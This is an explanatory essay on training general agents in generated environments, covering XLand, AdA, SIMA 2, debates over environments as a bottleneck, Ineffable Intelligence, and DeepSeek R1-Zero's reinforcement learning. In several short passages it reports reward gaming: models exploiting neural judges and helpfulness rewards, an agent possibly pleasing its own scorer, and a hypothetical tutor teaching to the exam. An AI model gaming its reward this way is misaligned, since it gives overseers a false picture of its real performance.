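DeepMind's XLand is a three-dimensional world of platforms, ramps and movable objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how software assembles each task from a layout, a game and one or two other players. Players can carry the objects, which are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player also has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

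Every goal in XLand is a combination of simple relations, such as holding a yellow sphere or being near a black cube. The simulator can check each relation, so it can compute rewards for any new game. A player earns one point for each step in which its goal is true, over a two-minute game of 900 steps. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. About 200 relations can be combined into more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games, and a world nine tiles square has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

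Most of these tasks would be useless to any given agent, so the system tests them first. The current agent and a player that acts at random each try every candidate task ten times. The system keeps a task if the agent clearly beats the random player but does not already do well, and if the random player scores low. Several agents train at the same time with different thresholds for these tests, and the system copies the settings of the more successful ones with small changes.

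DeepMind also had to encourage untrained agents to move objects. An agent in XLand cannot see its reward, and moving an object may undo a goal it has already met by luck. For the first two of five rounds of training, DeepMind therefore rewarded the agent for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. In experiments without this exercise or the selection of tasks, the agent learned nothing meaningful.

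The final agent, a single network trained on about 700,000 games, earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. The rest turned out to be impossible. Most of them required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. An agent needs only one rewarded step out of 900 to earn "some reward", so the results on 42 tasks designed by people are more informative. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900 on these, or at least 65% of the best possible score. They included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never trained on.

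In one of these tasks, the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues concede that the agent may have had a general habit of throwing objects when stuck, rather than looking for a ramp. The agent also missed some simple solutions. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, its opponent always tried to hold the yellow sphere. The agent learned to steal that sphere but did not deliberately pick up the purple one, which would have beaten yellow.

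Training one network on many games also gave it skills that helped it learn new games, as long as those games were also in XLand. After about half an hour of extra training on a new task, the XLand agent often improved dramatically, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely. AlphaZero's separate networks for each game had shown no comparable transfer.

### AdA: learning a new game in minutes

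The XLand agent had one attempt at each test task, while its successor, AdA, had several and needed to use the early ones to find out how the task worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023) added rules that change what objects do. In one game, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

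Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed during the test, so any improvement comes from what it remembers of earlier attempts. Training on many tasks has taught the network how to learn new ones, a technique known as meta-learning.

The new rules raised the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰. From these, DeepMind drew a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. One selection method keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and replaces the least useful task whenever a better one appears. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on random tasks. Agents also did better when trained on the full pool than on a pool of 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more from the extra tasks.

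AdA improved on over 80% of its test tasks when given more attempts. On 30 tasks designed by people, its scores rose from one attempt to the next about as fast as those of human players, although the humans complained of lag, which may have held them back. But AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play if each step is one observation. That practice at learning such games is why it could learn a new one in minutes. A developer can shorten the training time by running many copies at once, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, but the training is worth paying for only if the skill carries over to tasks that matter.

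Humans could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues note that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. They also showed AdA how people performed some tasks. The demonstrations worked remarkably well in some cases, but could not make up for the limits of the tasks on which AdA had trained.

### SIMA 2: practice inside a learned simulator

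Programmers had to write every object and rule in XLand. Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, instead generates a world from a text description or an opening image, and updates it as a person or an agent moves through it with a keyboard and mouse. It can produce a photorealistic sweet shop or forest.

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent trained in these worlds. The agent is a version of the Gemini language model that receives video of a virtual world and an instruction, and responds with key presses, mouse movements and words. After Gemini's pre-training, it learned from a large collection of recorded human play, and then from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Without this game training, two ordinary Gemini models succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in the training worlds, so what they had learned from text and images gave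 them very little ability to act.

The team then let SIMA 2 improve without further human demonstrations, using two more Gemini models. The first sets a task that the agent can probably achieve in its current situation. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and the second model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted effort, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings.

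SIMA 2 first practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. It succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first and at all of them by the end, with a higher average score than experienced human players. These scores came from the same model that had supplied the reward, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do whatever that model scored highly. That is harder to argue for another result. The trained agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 when researchers played with it and gave it instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour.

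In the Genie 3 experiment, the SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 in urban worlds and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop during training or a red mushroom during the test. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The team describes this as a first, preliminary example. Looking around and walking to a named object takes much the same skill in both settings, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new scenery than of transfer to new kinds of tasks.

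Training in virtual worlds also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. The agent scored about 15% lower than the Gemini model it came from on competition mathematics, 20% lower on hard science questions and 8% lower on programming. The team considers these losses modest, and they are small compared with the gain in its ability to act. Still, anyone trying to reach AGI by adding one environment after another would have to prevent training in each from eroding skills learned in the others.

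### Every generator has a limited range

POET can make a gap wider or a stump taller, but Clune points out that it cannot produce a door, a tyre swing, a lake to swim across or a game of chess, because its format for describing courses cannot represent them. XLand can generate a much wider range of tasks, though they are all about players and coloured shapes.

The number of tasks can be a misleading measure of their variety, which depends on the parts a designer combines to make them. A program that sets multiplication problems with pairs of 20-digit numbers can also produce nearly 10⁴⁰ tasks, but an agent that mastered them all could only multiply. Hughes and colleagues, several of whom worked on AdA, report that the agent began to gain fewer new abilities after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network, and conclude that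 AdA would almost certainly not remain open-ended with ten times as much computation.

Clune's answer was a generator that could in principle produce any environment. Clune's group had already built a neural network that creates training data for another network. In an early test, the second network learned to recognise handwritten digits from images that were unrecognisable to people, and it learned four times faster than from real digits. However, that test involved a single task with a known goal. When a generator can produce anything, useful environments may be too rare to find. Clune suggested that researchers might need to restrict the search to worlds with realistic physics, which makes the search easier but narrows the range of environments again.

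A learned simulator such as Genie 3 can produce environments that no programmer specified, but its training data limit what it can simulate. If the data rarely show how people repair a boiler or audit a company, it has little basis for simulating either. Training in such a simulator also complicates the claim that an agent has learned without human data, because an agent that never reads human text may still depend on human data through the simulator in which it practises or the model that sets its tasks.

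### Most random tasks teach nothing

A goal picked at random may be impossible to fail. "See a purple sphere or do not see a purple sphere" is a valid goal in XLand, and the agent meets it whatever it does. Other goals are impossible to meet, and many more are possible but too hard for the agent to ever earn a reward. It learns no more from these hard goals than from the impossible ones.

The selection methods deal with this fairly well. When Stooke and colleagues removed theirs from a later stage of training, the agent's 10th-percentile score, which reflects its weaker tasks, fell by about 65%. But a selection method can only select from the tasks the generator produces, and it requires testing each one for suitability. XLand needed 20 trial games for every candidate, and POET screened 512 new courses at a time. The testing has to continue throughout training, because a task that is too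 hard now may become suitable as the agent improves, and later too easy.

Checking whether a task is too hard for an agent is practical when a trial takes two minutes of simulated time. If the task is to run a business for a year, the check takes nearly as much time and compute as training on it. As a generator's range widens, any one agent can also use a smaller share of its output.

Language models can shorten the search for interesting tasks. Hughes and colleagues argue that these models have picked up a sense of what people find interesting from training on so much human writing, and can steer the search towards it. SIMA 2's task setter works this way. It uses what is on the screen to suggest a suitable goal, such as gathering berries, instead of proposing thousands of random ones. Because the method takes much of its guidance from human knowledge, its success is evidence that practice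 works on top of human data, but little evidence about whether it would work from scratch.

### How to score a task that nobody foresaw

XLand avoids this difficulty because it permits only goals that the simulator can check. That rule is sensible for a research project, but it severely restricts what an agent can learn. For example, no combination of "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing" can define what makes an explanation clear or a contract fair.

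Clune wanted the system to generate the reward along with the rest of the environment. That requires a way to judge whether the generated rewards and environments are good, but Clune left open what the generator's own reward should be. Rewarding it for novelty alone could fill the training with trivial differences, such as the endless ways a robot can fall over.

The SIMA Team uses a general model to judge every attempt. This is a big advance on writing a separate checking program for each task, and it works well when success is visible on the screen. A video can show whether the agent has reached a mushroom, but not whether a repaired engine will last or a reassured customer will come back. The model's judgements also have to meet Schaul's condition that feedback stay aligned during training, and if the same model also scores the test, a failure to meet that condition may go unnoticed.

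### The cost of physics and other minds

The POET developers chose a two-dimensional world partly because it was quick to simulate. XLand has solid objects that roll, fall and collide, but no cooking, sewing or plumbing. The SIMA Team observe that the complexity of such simulators depends on how much physical realism and how many objects and other agents their designers can include. Each addition takes work to build and computation to run.

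Genie 3 generates worlds that people would otherwise have to build, but practising in them takes a lot of computation. SIMA 2 needs one neural network to generate what it sees, another to set the task, another to choose its actions and another to score them. It can still practise this way, but matching the millions of games that AlphaZero played in a few hours would take far more computation than AlphaZero needed.

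People are harder to simulate than objects. XLand's agents trained with earlier versions of themselves, players that acted at random and players that did nothing. Stooke and colleagues found that later agents avoided conflicts more often when they had an alternative. An agent can learn from these training partners to guard a cube or dodge an opponent, but not to calm an angry patient or notice that a client is bluffing. A realistic simulated patient or client would have to behave much like a person, which is close to the ability the environment was supposed to produce.

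Clune thought that a population of agents in one world might develop language and culture. Any language they developed would be their own, so they would still have to learn ours. A language model can play the patient today, but only because it has learned from human text.

### What a learned simulator gets wrong

An agent that practises in Genie 3 learns how things behave in its generated worlds, including any behaviour that is unrealistic. If doors there open however the agent pushes them, it will learn to push without looking for the handle. More practice will not correct the mistake and may strengthen it, because the agent gets its reward every time. Hobson raised the same objection to training on engineering designs in a simulator.

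How accurate a simulated world must be depends on the task. Learning to find a mushroom requires a world that looks roughly right and stays consistent while the agent walks. Learning to repair a boiler also requires correct pressures, temperatures and materials, including those behind the casing, and a small error in any of these could lead the agent to learn a dangerous habit.

The Genie 3 experiment could not have revealed such errors, because the test worlds, though new to SIMA 2, came from the same generator as the training worlds. Any mistake that Genie 3 makes in every world would have helped the agent in both, and only a test outside the generator could expose it. The SIMA Team hope that skills learned in virtual worlds will eventually transfer to robots, but they tested SIMA 2 only in virtual worlds.

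## Human evolution and Ineffable Intelligence: learning from experience without human data

Programmers wrote the rules of XLand, and Genie 3 learned its worlds from recorded data. Human intelligence evolved without either. Natural selection produced a species that proves theorems and builds computers, with no expert examples to copy and no planned sequence of tasks. It works by trial and error, with reproduction as the score, though it isn't strictly reinforcement learning because it changes genes over generations instead of adjusting one agent's behaviour. So at least one environment can produce general intelligence from scratch. Whether AI developers could build another such environment depends partly on how unusual ours was.

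### Easy paths and hard paths

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would lead an ordinary training method to AGI. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most training produces only narrow skills, even on a complicated collection of tasks.

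An environment can reward general intelligence and still fail to produce it. Training improves an agent through small changes, so the agent can get stuck if every small step towards a better strategy scores worse than its current one. Walkers trained directly on POET's hard courses got stuck this way, standing in front of gaps they could have learned to cross.

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. People once expected chess to require general intelligence, but the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft were useless for anything else. Feedback on a task rewards an agent for doing that task, and nobody has a principled way to reward it for doing well on tasks it has never seen. Developers can add more tasks but cannot include everything an AGI would have to handle. They can also use regularisation, such as AlphaZero's penalty on large weights. Ngo expected this to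 help but saw little evidence that it would produce the kind of transfer that lets people do mathematics, which they never evolved to do.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment for it. Ngo argues that this doesn't show that environments that produce general intelligence are common, because anyone able to ask the question must have come from one.

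Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had already examined this selection effect in detail in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They compare a case where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

How much this weakens the argument from evolution depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of their kind. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so someone who finds that they are in one of those rooms should favour heads by 100 to 1. For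 evolution, the same reasoning gives odds of 1 to 1, so our existence doesn't favour either the possibility that intelligence evolves easily or the possibility that it is hard to evolve, because all evolved civilisations find that intelligence evolved in either case.

The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before anyone sees a room number, and equally likely afterwards. It also makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, which would outweigh almost any evidence against easy evolution. But the assumption has strange consequences, such as requiring anyone who gives the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Ngo's argument needs something like self-sampling, so a defender of self-indication could reject it, though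 more on philosophical grounds than biological ones.

Clever animals on other branches of the tree of life provide evidence that avoids the selection effect, because humans could have evolved without them. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses developed memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Evolution therefore doesn't seem to need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. However, the common ancestor may already have had some rare feature that made this possible, and none of these animals reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom add that humans may have prevented other animals from reaching it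 by taking over the niche of dominant tool-user.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. If a planet stays habitable for a time T, then among planets that succeed at all, the share that do so by time t is:

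(t/T)ⁿ

Human-level intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, out of perhaps 5.6 billion in which the planet can support life. If it required seven hard steps, about a fifth of successful planets would finish this early. If it required twenty, only about 1% would. A long series of hard steps is therefore unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But a single hard step might require many favourable conditions at once. The timing also can't be used to rule out a common dead end. If most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence, few will succeed, but the dead end won't affect the timing on those that do.

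### Animals with larger brains

Ngo suspects that human intelligence depended on a combination of conditions, which may include large social groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If all of them were necessary, an AI developer might have to reproduce several without knowing which ones mattered.

Ngo proposes a thought experiment to separate the effect of the environment from that of brain size. Another species is given as many neurons as humans have, with no extra weight or energy use. Its body stays the same while its brain evolves for a hundred million years. If easy paths are common, many species should end up doing advanced mathematics and discovering scientific laws.

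Ngo expects that most would not. Some animals are too solitary to benefit much from language, and others cannot handle complex tools. A species might also become so good at exploiting other animals that further intelligence would gain it little. These are plausible guesses, but nobody can run the experiment. Ngo points out that even if many species succeeded, the cause might be something they all share and a simulated agent would lack. One possibility is the limited storage capacity of DNA, which may have pushed evolution towards general solutions by leaving no room to store a separate one for every situation.

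Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful about what engineers could do, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Engineers could remove these disadvantages and provide tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a close copy of nature, and would save most of the computation needed for realistic physics.

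That assumes the engineers know which tasks reward general reasoning. Ngo warns that earlier researchers thought they knew too. POET reached its hardest courses by an unpredictable route, which suggests that a smooth series of tests is difficult to plan.

### Was computing power the real limit?

The writer Gwern Branwen objected, in a comment under Ngo's post, that a lack of environments was not holding the field back. Nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a simulator. Researchers still struggled to train one agent to play all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, and adding hundreds more games would not have helped. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, it did not even use all the text it had collected. In reinforcement learning, more computing power also means more data, because the agent can play more games. Gwern doubted that researchers would ever have so much computing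 power that their main problem would be finding tasks hard enough to use it on.

Ngo replied that we can't infer from slow progress in existing environments how much faster progress would be in better ones. He conceded that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the decades ahead, and suggested asking whether researchers would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years more advanced. If not, environments would become the bottleneck unless someone worked on them first.

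For several years, events supported Gwern's view. Developers trained larger models on more text, and the models became more capable across a wide range of tasks without anyone inventing a new kind of environment. AdA was a more mixed case, because both the size of its network and the limited richness of its tasks seem to have held it back.

Ngo's longer-term claim looks more plausible now. In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model had been used or soon would be. Developers had also begun to rely more on reinforcement learning, which requires someone to build tasks whose results a verifier can check.

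But needing more environments doesn't necessarily mean that progress will slow. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* (2025), mostly dismissed the argument that better environments would push AI progress above its existing trend. If that already fast trend continued for three years, AI systems would be able to complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. If Greenblatt was right, developers need better environments to maintain this pace, and so far they have been able to build them.

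### Who would teach the first speaker?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection under the same post. Language is hard to evolve because the ability to express complicated ideas is useless until others can understand them, and vice versa. Technology has a similar problem, since the abilities that a technological society rewards are less useful before that society exists. Byrnes suspected this was why evolution took so long. An AI trained on human text avoids the problem because the language already exists, and GPT-3 had picked up many human concepts from it.

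Ngo agreed and edited the post to mention this advantage. He also accepted that GPT-3 was a reason to think environments mattered less than he had believed. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, had shortened his own timelines for that reason. But Ngo doubted that GPT-3 could reason, and thought that training on text alone might stop producing improvements before a later version could reason either. He compared GPT-3 to Deep Blue, which played excellent chess without being generally intelligent.

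Byrnes was right about the value of text. He also thought that GPT-3's main limitation was its architecture (the design of its network) and that reasoning would need a different one, but this view has held up less well. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the same basic architecture, the transformer, and got much better reasoning by adding reinforcement learning. That partly supports Ngo's view that predicting text was not a sufficient task, although DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from text.

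Without human text, a population of agents would have to invent a language while learning everything else, and their environment might not reward doing so. Human evolution shows that this can happen, but apparently no other species on Earth has done it.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton argue that language models gained much more breadth than game-playing agents by training on human data, but lost much of those agents' ability to discover new knowledge for themselves. The game-playing agents, in their account, "did not leap the gap between simulation" and the open-ended problems of the real world. Agents that learn from experience are supposed to have both the breadth and the ability to discover.

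Such an agent would learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as words. It might also stop reasoning in human language. Silver and Sutton point out that a model trained to imitate the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and would have needed experiments to find a better explanation.

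Their most important proposal is to base an agent's reward on the consequences of its actions. At present, an expert often scores a model's answer by reading it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because nobody has tried the advice yet, and argue that it prevents an agent from finding strategies the expert would underrate. If someone instead bakes a cake from the agent's recipe and reports that it tasted good, the agent has received what they call a grounded reward. They keep people involved, but as part of the agent's environment, and note that a dog learns entirely from experience, much of which involves humans.

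This partly answers the problem of scoring a task that nobody foresaw. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could choose a combination of heart rate, sleep and daily steps as the reward, and the user's later satisfaction would correct that choice. Schaul had observed that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot repair its own feedback. Here the user repairs it from outside the system, but the repair may not always come in time. An agent rewarded for a language pupil's exam results could learn to coach for the exam, and the pupil might be satisfied until a first conversation with a native speaker showed that they could not speak the language well. Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to correct many such mistakes but offer no guarantee.

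Waiting for consequences also takes time. Suppose an agent teaches Spanish and gets its reward from an exam after three months. With a million pupils at once, it would receive four million results a year. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, and this agent would need over five years to collect as many results. The agent would need far fewer results if it already knew Spanish from human text, which is a good reason not to start from scratch. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experience takes may slow down AI that improves itself.

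Even AlphaProof, the main example of the new approach in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", started from around a hundred thousand human proofs before it generated a hundred million of its own.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). The company dates from November 2025. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, which Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. One backer, the British government investment programme Sovereign AI, also offers the company access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply computing power from Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts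 his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026).

Ineffable Intelligence aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, which is a more ambitious goal than AGI. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, another investor, describe the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is supposed to begin with basic motor skills, learn from the results of its actions, and eventually rediscover language, mathematics and science. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, adds that the agents will learn inside simulated worlds.

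In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver called human data "a kind of fossil fuel", a shortcut that he said would not lead to superintelligence. Kahn illustrates the reasoning with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Human judges scoring each move would have taught the program not to play it.

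This is a good argument against using human opinion as the reward, but a weaker one against starting with human data, because the version of AlphaGo that played move 37 had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so it is better evidence for Silver's position, though only for a game with exact rules and a clear winner.

Three of the six cofounders Ineffable named in September 2026 (Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh) had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. AlphaStar performed very poorly when trained without human data, which is some of the best evidence against the new company's plan. The team will need a better way to explore worlds that are much less orderly than StarCraft.

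EQT Ventures, one of the company's investors, points out in *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* that natural selection had no earlier intelligence to imitate. This shows that intelligence can arise without imitation, but because of the selection effect, it gives little reason to think that intelligence will arise in a world designed by a start-up.

The company had no product by September 2026, according to Constantin, and appears to have published no results as of early December. Investors are therefore relying on what Silver and his colleagues achieved elsewhere.

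### The big world hypothesis

Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can only approximate the world, and has to keep updating its approximation.

For example, an agent that plans deliveries in a large city can't store the state of every road, lift and loading bay, and many of them will have changed by next week. It does better to learn what matters on its current routes and revise that as it goes. More human data would not remove this need, because no dataset can record changes that haven't happened yet. The hypothesis therefore supports learning from experience and counts against any system that stops learning after release.

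An agent that never stops learning must avoid catastrophic forgetting, which is when new learning overwrites what it already knows. SIMA 2 lost some of its mathematical ability this way. Sutton considers the problem "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm that he and Javed call continual backprop.

The same hypothesis counts against learning in simulation, because a simulator is also much smaller than the world and leaves things out. If the simulated city has no broken lifts, the delivery agent will never learn to allow for them. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton and Silver wrote the case for the era of experience together, but Sutton's hypothesis is a serious problem for a company that plans to train its agents in simulated worlds.

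Silver could accept the hypothesis and still train agents in simulation first. A simulator much richer than AdA's might teach an agent how to learn in general, and the agent could then correct its mistaken beliefs in the real world. It would have to learn there at real-world speed, so the benefit of simulation would depend on how much it still had to learn. Nobody has yet shown that an agent trained without human data can move from a simulated world to ordinary human work.

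### What would settle the question

Ineffable could test Huang and Lin's claim that the agent might rediscover language and mathematics. It could place agents in a world with no human text or recorded behaviour and see whether they develop arithmetic, or a language that can describe situations its speakers have never met. The result would count only if no model trained on human data generated the world, set the tasks or judged the attempts. The designers would also have to disclose what they rewarded, because a world "built to teach" could contain a great deal of human help, as OpenAI Five's rewards did.

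The agents would also have to do well outside the world they trained in. After training, another team could build environments with different physics and kinds of tasks, then give the trained agents and untrained copies equal practice in them. The first XLand agent passed a narrow version of this test, on new tasks within XLand. A comparable advantage at repairing machines or running experiments would be strong evidence that general skills can come from experience alone. To support Silver's larger claim that human data is a dead end, Ineffable's agents would eventually have to do something important that systems trained on human data could not.

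Failure would be harder to interpret. If the agents learned only narrow skills, a defender of the approach could say that their world was not rich enough, and under the hard paths hypothesis that might be true. There would be stronger evidence against the approach if the agents kept levelling off as Ineffable gave them richer worlds and more computing power. The most useful comparison would give the same worlds and total computing budget to an agent that starts from a base model. If that agent learned faster and became more capable, starting without human data would look impractical, even if it remained possible in principle.

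## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on top of human text

The leading AI developers apply reinforcement learning to a base model trained on human data, which changes what the environment has to provide. POET and XLand had to generate a wide range of tasks before an agent could learn a wide range of skills, whereas a base model trained on text about law, cookery and algebra can already attempt tasks in all three, though often badly. The value of reinforcement learning then depends on how much practice can improve these attempts and whether the improvement spreads to tasks the model has not practised.

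Human text also makes the practice possible. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one from a list of roughly 100,000. An untrained model picking at random would practically never write a correct solution to an algebra problem, so it would have no success to learn from. A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, and even a random game ends with a winner. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why AlphaGo Zero could start from nothing and a language model cannot.

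### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The best-documented example is R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek described in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before its final answer.

The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answer against the known one, and for coding problems, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. The program rewarded correct attempts and the use of the required format for the reasoning and answer, but it did not score the reasoning. Guo and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a neural network to judge the attempts because they had found that models learn to exploit a neural judge during long training.

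The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt i earned reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and we leave out the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been 3.87, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rare.

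Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in a pointless detour on the way to a correct answer. Over many questions, though, useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, and the effects of the detours tend to cancel out. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

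The group's average score works a little like an equally strong opponent in self-play. As the model improves, the average rises, and an attempt has to score higher to be reinforced. But unlike an opponent, the average doesn't make the questions harder, so someone has to supply questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this during the reinforcement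 learning.

### What "Zero" leaves out

Developers usually train a base model on worked examples before they begin reinforcement learning. "Zero" means that DeepSeek skipped this stage, so R1-Zero had no human solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning. It still depended on human data, because people wrote most of the base model's training text and many of the questions and reference answers.

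That text included a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had therefore seen many examples of step-by-step reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason much better without imitating human solutions at the final stage, but it isn't bootstrap reinforcement learning in Ineffable Intelligence's sense.

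R1-Zero also improved unevenly. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples, other kinds of writing, and rewards from models trained to judge whether an answer was helpful and safe. R1-Zero and R1 scored 77.9% and 79.8% on AIME, but 24.7% and 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended requests. Training on questions with checkable answers had done little for tasks without them. DeepSeek used the helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because the model began to exploit them if training went on longer.

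### Does practice add ability or only reliability?

A model whose success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 90% has clearly improved, but it is harder to say whether it has learned anything new, since it could already solve the problem occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what this training can achieve.

Yue and colleagues tested this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. They used several families of models and tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They started from base models, except in programming and images, where most of the starting models had already had some further training. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually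 overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

In one experiment, they trained a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

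Both columns can be right. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Within 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero, the average success rate for a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. On AIME, Yue and colleagues found that a base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems, while its trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and no others.

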